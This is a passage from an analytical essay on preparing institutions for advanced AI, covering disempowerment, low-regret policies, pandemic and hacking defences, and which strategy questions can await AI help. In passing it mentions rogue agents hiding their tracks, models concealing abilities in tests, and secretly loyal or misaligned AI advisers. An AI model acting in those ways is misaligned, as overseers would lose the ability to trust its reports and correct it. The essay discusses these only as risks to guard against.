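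Sahoo's simulation of a world after AGI, in which governments respond mainly to visible crises, shows the danger of relying on speed. Each crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work, officials hand more decisions to AI to save time, and people lose the skills they would need to question those decisions. The AI systems keep applying the values their designers originally gave them. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal rights to contest decisions and important issues are guaranteed a share of attention.

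Those dates deserve little weight because they depend on the simulation's assumptions about how institutions behave, and nobody has yet observed a government after AGI. The reasoning about appeals is more useful. A right to contest an AI's decision is worthless once nobody understands the decision well enough to contest it, so governments would have to keep paying for human expertise even when it seemed wasteful.

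Sahoo accepts that waste. He proposes budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority can change, a class of important decisions that people themselves must deliberate on, and limits on how far money can flow into politics. Protected budgets are compatible with Torges's plans, but mandatory human deliberation is harder to reconcile with a legislature that is already too slow. The legislature might partly resolve this by using AI freely to check the executive and reserving final decisions for people. Even that requires care about who supplies the AI, as the example of the fictional council that relied on Apex AI's economic models shows.

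### Whether votes and property would be enough

Democracies' treatment of retired people is evidence against the disempowerment argument. Retired people don't serve in the army and most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If everyone were in their position, elections might still keep governments responsive.

A pensioner's vote works because other people enforce it. If a government cancelled an election, judges could object, officials could resign and soldiers could refuse to clear protesters from the streets. Without those people, a government might be able to ignore the vote. But if AI systems upheld election results as reliably as people do, voting could keep working after labour lost its value. Much of the danger therefore depends on how developers and governments design those systems, which is a more tractable problem than preserving the economic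 value of human work.

Countries that rely on oil revenue provide a rough test, since their governments depend less on taxing work. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous public services but give citizens little say in government. Norway has also earned a great deal from oil but remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. This evidence is weak, though, because both kinds of state still need human soldiers and police.

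Ownership might also protect people. A reader of MacAskill's overview objected that many people have investments and would still have them if their labour became worthless. The reader cited a Foresight Institute idea for public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to every citizen. Even a small stake could be worth a lot. If output per person rose tenfold and such a fund divided 5% of total output equally among everyone, each person would receive half of today's output per person.

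A fund with 5% of the shares could pay citizens an income, but it wouldn't give them control of the companies. Citizens living on its dividends would have no equivalent of workers' power to withhold their labour, and they would rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Ownership would do more for their independence if they held the shares directly, with voting rights, and if no government could easily cancel the shares. These design questions will probably be easier to settle before the shares become enormously valuable.

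### Whether designs drafted now would fit

Institutions have adapted to new technologies before, often without a plan. Ball mentions the railways, which helped create the modern corporation with its professional managers. Governments can also adapt quickly after a shock. In 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, the McMahon Act put American atomic energy under civilian control. A federation founded by Manhattan Project scientists supported the act. Bureaucracies can slow the adoption of a technology, which gives institutions more time to adapt. The US Air Force resisted drones until wartime demand forced it to expand their use, and the defense secretary, Robert Gates, compared the process to pulling teeth.

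But in all these cases governments still needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so citizens kept their bargaining power while institutions adapted. AI might remove that power while institutions are still adapting. Preparation also takes time. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, assumes in one essay that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI.

But detailed designs may go out of date quickly. If OpenAI doesn't try to write a model spec for more than three months ahead, probably no one can write a constitution for a world of superintelligent officials. MacAskill's comparison with the American Constitutional Convention suggests the more modest aim of agreeing on a process for making and revising decisions rather than on a final outcome. Some drafts are also much less likely to be wasted, such as rules for autonomous weapons and requirements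 to log government AI use. These apply to systems that already exist, and Congress could add them to next year's defence bill.

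## The case for measures that pay off however AI develops

Limits on autonomous weapons and logs of government AI use would be worth having even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Some researchers want most preparation to meet that standard, because nobody knows how quickly AI will develop or what it will be able to do. They look for measures that help in many possible futures and that people can support without agreeing on a forecast.

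Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164. How a question is framed can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

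Sarma and colleagues would therefore use forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. Plans for hard scenarios also tend to produce tools that are useful in easier ones. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* makes a similar argument for building up government capacity early. Its main assumptions are that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that the technology's abilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. A sceptic who puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% could accept all three assumptions.

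### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should plan around superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet. This comparison allows for large effects, but they expect those effects to spread gradually, because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators after each new ability appears. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the forecasters think that superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun are possible within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect year-on-year economic growth.

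Their main policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures to control superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be normal. The main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality, and restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, for example, would probably add to them.

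Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because criminals can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Derek Thompson pressed this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted much of the economic argument but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government powers, such as stopping companies from selling their models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

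They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that the public can use models at most a few months behind the best ones. To widen that gap, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and then perhaps paid access to the rest. They compare this to American restrictions on encryption software, which courts and officials eventually rolled back, and note that encryption went on to make online banking possible.

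Encryption is a convenient example for their argument because it mostly protects people. Their example of automated tools for finding software flaws is more relevant, because attackers can use those too. For years, these tools have scanned for flaws better than people can, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most because they have deeper access to their own systems. They may not have the same advantage against a model that helps someone design a virus, since people can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

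The incidents of 2026 led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise some of this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. But they think they were right to expect continuity, because rogue agents came to public attention while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that covered their tracks well wouldn't have come to public attention. The known incidents are therefore weak evidence of how well the most careful agents can hide.

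They still recommend identifying particular dangers and building defences against each one, starting with hacking and including biological weapons and military AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, for instance because AI starts improving itself. The main reason other researchers want to prepare for more is that such a discontinuity is possible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can label some risks speculative and give them low priority, or wait until a risk is immediate before preparing.

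### The Institute for Progress tests

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) take the discontinuity seriously in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the IFP report with 23 recommendations. They don't claim that it is coming. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but independent testing by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. They want to act anyway, partly because an unprepared government might respond to a scare with something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. Each measure has to pass five tests:

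1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

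A measure is low-regret if it passes the third test. The fourth test would rule out a long pause by American companies alone, and the fifth would probably rule out most licensing schemes. The remaining measures, which Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, fall into seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification of agreements, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy.

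### What a government would need in an emergency

If a company's AI began to improve much faster than anyone expected, officials would need to find out, understand it, have the legal power to act, and know what to do. The US government is poorly equipped for most of this.

Officials learn about AI research mainly from what companies choose to publish. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's reporting duty has important limits too, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

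To improve transparency, IFP recommends that Congress require companies to report risks and incidents. IFP supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, under which companies would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These rules would clearly help with accidents that a company notices, but they would help less with an intelligence explosion, which could begin without any accident. The best warning signs would be figures such as the share of research that AI does without human review, or how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. IFP wants companies to publish these figures but doesn't want the law to require it, so a company that was pulling ahead could stop publishing them.

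Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s. They want officials to track several indicators in real time and decide in advance which results should make them change their plans. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure had reached 26% by August 2026. That figure may not measure quite the same thing, but a planner who had adopted the trigger should already be preparing for what happens after it.

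Government also needs people who can judge such figures. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small US agency that tests frontier models, but considers the agency's autonomy more important than its size. CAISI would have a direct line to a White House or cabinet-level official, place staff inside AI companies, and be able to pay those companies for safety research. Its expertise would also be useful for ordinary problems such as cybersecurity, so the measure easily passes the third test. The weak point is independence, because an agency that relies on companies for access and funds some of their work may hesitate to tell the president that one of them is dangerous.

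The president already has broad powers to act quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the Defense Production Act, and the government has restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos model. But those powers may be badly suited to a particular emergency, and officials need to know who is in charge. IFP wants the White House to make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI, with CAISI advising the agencies responsible for disease, hacking and finance. Companies also need legal protection, because they might be accused of collusion if they share information about an attack on their models. One bill would give them only a defence to raise in court, probably after long and expensive litigation. IFP wants judges to be required to dismiss such cases promptly.

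Plans cost the least to prepare. Researchers at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI write in *Planning and Preparedness* that they commonly find in their work that people have to develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. They are also looking for "no regret" investments that would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. IFP's risk-management recommendation applies this idea to planning for the "day after" explosive growth in AI capabilities. CAISI would work with companies and outside experts on guidelines that set the thresholds for IFP's if-then pacing, the amount of human oversight automated research needs, and how a company that crossed a threshold could change course without going bankrupt.

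The guidelines wouldn't bind anyone, and IFP thinks that most of their value lies in government and industry planning together. That seems plausible, but only if the planning includes the people who would have to act. A rehearsal might show, for instance, that two agencies each expect the other to call the company. IFP proposes something close to a rehearsal for verifying agreements, in which teams with real computer clusters would sign mock agreements and could then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else had cheated.

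### Resilience against hacking

Better defences can also make a slowdown less necessary. IFP argues that Mythos needn't have led to any restrictions if computer systems had been secure and defenders had been able to fix new flaws quickly. So people who want fast progress and people who fear it both have reasons to pay for better security.

Operation Patchlight, one of IFP's resilience proposals, would give maintainers of critical infrastructure and open-source software free AI tools for three years to find and fix flaws. Another, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of error. Both would save money even if AI stopped improving.

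IFP estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the best American ones, and it expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy something like Mythos widely by the end of 2026. A three-year programme would finish far too late for that. But IFP also says that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, which means they roughly triple in eight. Defenders with early access to the newest models would therefore have much better tools than most attackers. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would need help to use that advantage because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, they currently lack the capacity to defend themselves.

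### Pandemic defences

Pandemics are the best example of a danger worth preparing for however AI develops, because natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks are already serious risks. AI could increase those risks. IFP says that, as of mid-2025, AI had given novices no significant measured help in making biological weapons, but that models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

IFP also explains why defenders can't wait for better AI. Any advance in AI is likely to help attackers sooner, because they mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply. Defenders mostly lack factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take time to build however good the AI is.

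Todd describes four defences that work together. The first warning would come from sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater and looking for anything growing exponentially. Unlike a test for a known disease, this could detect a new virus. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow fast. If infections double every three days, a system that detects a virus when 1 person in 10,000 has it gives about 20 days' more warning than one that detects it at 1 in 100.

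In a pandemic, protective equipment would let essential workers keep supplying food, water and electricity. Governments would need large stockpiles because factories couldn't make enough masks in the first few weeks. Ultraviolet light and filters could clean the air in buildings even if no one knew which virus was spreading.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks cut transmission by 40%, clean air cuts it by 50%, and the effects multiply, each person infects only 0.9 others (3 × 0.6 × 0.5). After 20 rounds of infection, which is 100 days if each takes five, new cases per round would have fallen by almost 90%. With clean air alone, each person would infect 1.5 others, and new cases per round would have grown more than 3,000-fold over the same period, unless the virus ran out of people to infect. Partial measures that would each fail alone can therefore be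 enough together, and they give manufacturers time to produce a vaccine that stops the virus from coming back.

These defences are at different stages. The United States already monitors travellers, wastewater and hospital samples, and IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year adding broad genetic sequencing to those networks. That yearly sum is about half of what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity by its 2026 announcement. Air cleaning is less advanced, and IFP is still asking for large trials of far-UVC light and glycol vapours. For vaccines and drugs, it wants the government to pay for factories that stay ready between pandemics and to promise to buy antivirals that work against many viruses.

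The combination wouldn't stop every outbreak. Todd mentions mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life and which could persist in the environment. If people caught an infection from soil or dust, reducing spread between people would not end the outbreak. Masks and filters would still help, but people might need them indefinitely.

Kapoor and Narayanan also support biological defences, including better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so this is one of the few areas on which all these authors agree. Even so, too little has been done. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they explain that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of these. The president alone can issue an order restricting a company. A government that can't manage ordinary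 policy may choose an extraordinary measure like this because it is easier, even if it works less well.

### The grand challenges without AGI

Several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges already exist in milder forms. Armies are developing autonomous weapons, governments use AI for surveillance, and a few companies control the best models and most of the computing power behind them. Competition pushes those companies to release products before they fully understand them. If AGI took another 30 years, these problems would keep growing as ordinary AI spread.

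Working on them now could also make AGI safer when it came. A country that had learned to audit its AI systems and share their benefits would have institutions to build on, and would be better placed to govern more powerful systems than one that had spent those decades concentrating wealth and weakening its courts.

This argument applies to some challenges more than others. The question of who owns other star systems hardly arises without very advanced technology, and digital minds matter much less if AI systems never have experiences. A solution to the mild form of a challenge may also fail against the severe form. Antitrust law can limit a company's market share, but it would be little use against a company that controlled the army's robots. The argument is strongest for things like independent auditors and trained officials, because the same people can deal with worse problems later.

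### Whose regret counts

IFP's list also includes measures that many people would regret. IFP wants stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more power lines, and faster approval of data centres. It thinks policy could, in the best case, extend the American lead in models from eight months to more than two years, and that American companies could use the extra time to make AI safer.

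They could also use it to build more powerful AI. Someone who shares Christiano's fears might think that extra data centres bring the danger closer, and would probably not call them low-regret. Many people object to data centres for other reasons. IFP itself cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest intervention, but say that reasonable people can disagree about them and that the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Stricter controls might also make China less willing to offer the cooperation that IFP hopes for in its section on diplomacy.

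These measures pass the tests only for someone who already believes that a longer American lead makes the world safer, which is close to the kind of contested position Todd tried to avoid. The rest of IFP's list doesn't depend on that belief, so a reader who rejects everything about competition with China could still support the proposals on pandemics, hacking and incident reports.

### Whether the measures are strong enough

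People usually call a measure low-regret if they wouldn't regret it even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared. But they might still regret doing too little if AI turned out to be more dangerous. In decision theory, regret is the difference between a choice's outcome and the best outcome achievable in the same circumstances, so it can arise in either case. The table compares four policies, using invented outcomes for illustration.

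| Policy | Outcome if AI is normal | Outcome if AI is explosive | Regret if normal | Regret if explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | 5 | 70 |
| Resilience only | 5 | −70 | 0 | 40 |
| Resilience, with limits ready to activate | 4 | −40 | 1 | 10 |
| Strict limits now | −20 | −30 | 25 | 0 |

Choosing resilience alone causes no regret if AI is normal, but a lot if it is explosive. Vaccines and secure software would remove some of the ways a misaligned AI or a dictator could do harm, but they wouldn't stop either from taking power. Whether resilience alone is better than strict limits now depends on how likely explosive AI is. With these numbers, strict limits are the better choice if that chance is above about 38%. Finding measures that everyone accepts therefore can't settle the disagreement about risk.

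Preparing limits in advance, as IFP proposes with its thresholds, looks much better. In this example, it is the best policy for anyone who puts the chance of explosive AI between about 3% and 71%, which includes most people in this debate. But that assumes the limits take effect when needed. If they failed half the time, and each failure had an outcome of −71, the range would shrink to about 6% to 48%. They could fail because a model hid its abilities in tests, a company kept its progress secret, or officials took too long to act.

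Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the institution-building they recommend may come too late, and they treat that as a reason to hurry. It is also a reason to judge low-regret measures by how soon they would work. Agencies could agree within weeks on who is in charge, and a government could start stockpiling masks this year, but rewriting hundreds of millions of lines of code or building new vaccine factories would take much longer.

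## Which questions can be left to later AI systems

It may be possible to leave research to later AI systems, but not vaccine factories, which take years to build however clever the builder is. Work on digital minds, space law or the alignment of superintelligence consists mostly of thinking, and AI may soon greatly reduce the time and labor this takes. If that happens before anyone has to settle these questions, the people who study them today could have spent their time on more urgent work.

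### Research for the decisions that come first

*Which questions can’t we punt?*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a rule for choosing which questions to research now and which to punt, or leave for later. AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time for. The essay argues that AI will at some point greatly increase the amount of research people can do, so that everything done before then will look tiny by comparison. The early research will have mattered only if someone used it in the meantime, or if it made the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

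They therefore want more researchers to focus on what they call the early period, which ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research has grown a hundredfold, so that the new capacity has time to produce results. They roughly guess that this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They don't rely on any single forecast of AI progress, but they assume progress will be fairly continuous, with small transformations usually coming before the corresponding big ones.

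Suppose 100 people do this research today. If research effort grows a hundredfold, the field will have the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, who together could do a current researcher's yearly work in about 53 minutes and the work of a 40-year career in 35 hours. Someone who spends next year on a question that doesn't need an answer before that increase would therefore save the future field less than an hour.

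How neglected a topic is depends partly on how much work later AI systems will do on it. One more person in a field of 30 adds a thirtieth to the effort, but if the equivalent of 10,000 researchers will work on the problem before the decision, the same person adds about a ten-thousandth. A topic that almost nobody studies today may therefore not be neglected. The essay argues that an area's importance and past neglect aren't enough to justify working on it.

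### What would stay and what would wait

Five clusters of questions pass their test:

- The early period itself. Researchers would study how AI is likely to develop, how concentrated the industry will become, which transformative effects will come first and which institutions will keep up.
- Early challenges. It isn't clear whether AI that falls short of superintelligence could seek power, enable a coup or greatly increase the danger from biological weapons. People also need to predict which checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on a larger role, because they can't safely wait to find out.
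- Preparation for later periods. Some conditions at the end of the early period will make a good outcome more likely, and some early choices will be hard to reverse. The authors would look roughly as far ahead as a hundredfold growth of the world economy, since they doubt anyone can reason reliably about what comes after that.
- Levers. People may be able to influence what AI automates first, how near-term systems behave, and whether tools for coordination help the public more than they help people who want to collude.
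- Foundations. These include what sort of thing an AI system is, and how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could get along. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, so better concepts could make its later work more useful.

The authors would start by assuming that a question about a later stage can wait, and change their minds only if they found a specific reason to work on it early. Their rule divides most areas in two:

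| Area | Leave for later | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could serve as stepping stones |
| Alignment | Aligning a superintelligence that arrives in a world much like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions against later ones |
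| Space | How to divide up the galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts and some scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would make a misaligned system prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether systems capable of making deals will appear early |
| Digital minds | Exactly how companies should respond to different kinds of self-report | Provisional protections, and which early decisions might stick |

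This rule counts against two of the eight projects on Forethought's list, the broker for deals with AI systems and the space think tank. But the authors would still make a low-effort first attempt at many questions they postpone, in case they have misjudged the timing.

### How a small chance changes the answer

Postponing a question is safe only if help arrives before the decision. Suppose early research on it is worth 100 units if people have to decide without AI help, and 1 unit if the help comes in time. Its expected value depends on the chance that the decision comes first:

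| Chance that the decision comes first | Expected value of early research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 26 |
| 50% | 51 |

A 10% chance that AI help will arrive too late for a question makes early research on it 11 times as valuable as it would be if help were certain to arrive in time. That is a ninth of the value of research on a question that is sure to need an answer before help arrives, so urgent questions deserve most of the effort. But someone should choose the less urgent question if it is ten times as important or they are ten times as good at it.

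With the logarithmic returns described earlier, two equally important and tractable questions should get researchers roughly in proportion to the probability that each will arise before AI can help with it. If 1,000 people worked on a question that was certain to arise before then, about 100 should work on one with a 10% chance of doing so. About 1,000 people work on alignment and control by 80,000 Hours' estimate, while digital minds, space and several related questions have a few tens of people between them. Even after a tenfold discount for help from later AI, those areas may have too few people.

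This calculation assumes that early research is equally useful whether or not AI help arrives in time. If leaders must make a decision before good AI advice is available, they will probably be in a hurry and may ignore research papers. But they would also have nothing else to go on, which could make the research more useful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the table's values could be too high or too low.

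### Why the help might come too late

A hundredfold increase in research capacity could happen inside one company, which would be tempted to use most of its computing power to speed up its own AI development. Officials and independent researchers might get little of that capacity until after the most important decisions had been made. Contracts guaranteeing them access would be good evidence against this worry, especially if companies honored them when computing power was scarce.

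Some work, such as negotiating treaties, also takes calendar time. If countries will need a treaty in six years and will take four years to agree on it, somebody has to start within two years, which is three years before the essay's best guess for the end of the early period. Coalitions take time to build too, and precedents such as the first model specs may last. The essay largely accepts this and allows for questions that need so many years of thought that people must start now.

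Decision-makers may also ignore the advice when it comes. The authors warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI on strategy. A minister could have good reasons not to, because an AI adviser might be misaligned or secretly loyal to somebody, and convincing nonsense is easy to produce. People who had already studied the question would be better able to tell good advice from bad. A government could test how its officials respond to AI advice before much is at stake, by giving them both sound and subtly flawed advice on past decisions and seeing which they followed.

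There may also be questions that people should answer themselves, however good AI becomes. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* separates the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that humans ought to answer anyway, and raises the concern that people currently make mistakes in both directions. How to share the wealth from AI is partly a question for humans. An AI system could work out what each option would cost, but citizens might reasonably object if it also chose one.

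### Engineering before judgement

Strategic advice may also come late because AI learns other skills first. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen tests and demonstrations in which AI systems did research that a computer could score. The AI beat human experts in several of them.

In safety research, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers were several AI agents that worked in parallel to improve how a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this setup as practice because people will eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison. The stronger model's performance gave them a score to improve, which most research on strategy doesn't have.

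In 2025 two AI systems wrote papers that passed peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist submitted three papers to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A system called Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, however. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that were accepted. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

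Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, and more credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

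They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers, though nearly all the colleagues whom the team surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix. The failures were mostly of judgement:

- The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five.
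- They misjudged their resources. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent, although neither paper had met the agents' own standard.
- They responded badly to criticism. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over some fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research.
- They forgot instructions. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

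The AI reviewers did better than the agents. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could train agents using its judgements as the missing score. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors accepted most of the AI's papers on, say, 20 unpublished questions, the case that AI lacks research judgement would be much weaker.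 Adding some good human papers would show whether the AI reviewers can recognise quality. The same method would work for strategy, since an agent could attempt the question from an unpublished paper on space law or digital minds.

If AI does become good at engineering well before it acquires good judgement, fewer questions can wait, even by the essay's own rule. The early period would last until AI could do strategic research, and the essay acknowledges that a great deal could happen in that period if strategy is one of the last skills AI acquires. By the time it ends, AI might already have automated much of science, industry and war.

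### Changing the order

People may be able to influence which skills AI develops first. In *The first type of transformative AI?*, Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argue against the assumption that the most dangerous systems will arrive in a world that earlier AI has left more or less unchanged. Vaintrob thinks that most preparation for advanced AI could turn out to be nearly worthless if this assumption is wrong. The public might suddenly be willing to support drastic measures that nobody had designed, or governments might be unable to cope. Huge amounts of AI labour might be available for safety research, but people might have no idea how to organise it.

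She thinks that working out which changes AI will bring first is at least as important as predicting when AGI will arrive, though it gets much less attention. If AI improves forecasting and negotiation before it transforms weapons, leaders will have better advice when the new weapons arrive. Otherwise, they will have to manage those weapons with today's institutions.

Forethought wants to bring AI help with macrostrategy forward by three to six months. In the earlier example, the field's capacity eventually reached the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. Having that capacity three months sooner would add 2,500 researcher-years of work. Even if all 100 present researchers spent a whole year bringing it forward, they would gain 25 times the work they gave up. The extra work would help only if the AI's research was good and some important decision came late enough to benefit from it.

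AI probably won't become good at strategy on its own as quickly as it becomes good at programming. Developers can check a program by running it, but they have no comparable way to check a proposal for governing digital minds. The people who rate a model's answers during training may not be good judges of strategy, and there are few examples of excellent strategic thinking for a model to learn from.

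The most direct remedy is to create more data. Oesterheld and colleagues have built a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people. Forethought would like much more data of this kind, perhaps rated by philosophy graduate students, and thinks that training would need dozens of times as many ratings. It also wants tests that distinguish good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness and the avoidance of taboo conclusions. A useful test of progress would be whether a model's ratings of new arguments match experts' ratings as closely as the experts' ratings match one another. The test should include cases where the user wants to hear the weaker argument.

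Besides data, researchers would need software that lets many AI systems build on one another's findings, as journals and peer review do for people, and managers who knew how to get good work out of each new model. Organisations would need a reputation for reliable work and, ideally, early commitments from decision-makers to consult AI research where appropriate.

They would also need computing power. Forethought expects to need far more than $100 million to run models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each spent about $1,100 on model use in six days, or $67,000 a year at the same rate. Running 10,000 of them for a year would cost about $670 million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, which would reduce this to about $42 million after two years.

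That estimate is for current agents, which weren't good enough, and better ones may cost more. Money may also not be the main constraint, because in an intelligence explosion everyone would want the same chips and models. Forethought therefore suggests getting AI companies and computing providers to promise access in advance.

### Tools that could help sooner

Other tools could work with roughly the abilities that AI already has:

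- Forecasting. A public platform could run the best forecasting models and give anyone a probability for an important event. Another could set out the likely consequences of different policies.
- Fact-checking. A system could collect a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises, check how they turned out and publish a reliability rating. Forethought suggests starting with the predictions of well-known pundits.
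- Negotiation. In a dispute over ten issues with three options each, there are 59,049 possible agreements. People can discuss only a few of them, but an AI system could search for the ones that every side might accept.
- Personal advice. Many people may soon let AI agents manage their schedules and decisions. Forethought wants someone to build one that helps users act on their considered preferences instead of their impulses.

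Much of the benefit of fact-checking would come from deterrence, because public figures would have more reason to be accurate if they knew anyone could see their record. A rating system would also become powerful enough to be worth corrupting, so outsiders would need a way to check how it worked.

Forecasts are the easiest of these to evaluate, since they can eventually be checked against what happens. Scenario planning is harder to evaluate. A practitioner who commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* said that the main value of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. An AI system could therefore produce better scenarios and still leave those people less prepared. A trial could test this by giving some officials AI-generated scenarios, having others spend the same amount of time making their own, and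 comparing how well the two groups handle a simulated crisis.

All these tools could also help the wrong people. One reader of Vaintrob's summary worried that a government with authoritarian tendencies might get the best strategic tools first and use them to make its power permanent, without the public ever learning the tools existed. Negotiation tools could help companies or plotters collude against everyone else. Defenders have one advantage because checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than designing a good one. But they can check only the proposals they see, and a clever author may hide what a proposal does. Giving more people access to the tools would help, as it would with other forms of exclusive access that could enable a coup.

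### How fast the loop could run

How many questions can wait also depends on the speed of AI progress. Suppose AI starts to give good strategic advice when the hardest decisions are still a year away at the ordinary pace of progress. If progress has become ten times faster, people have only about five weeks to use the advice.

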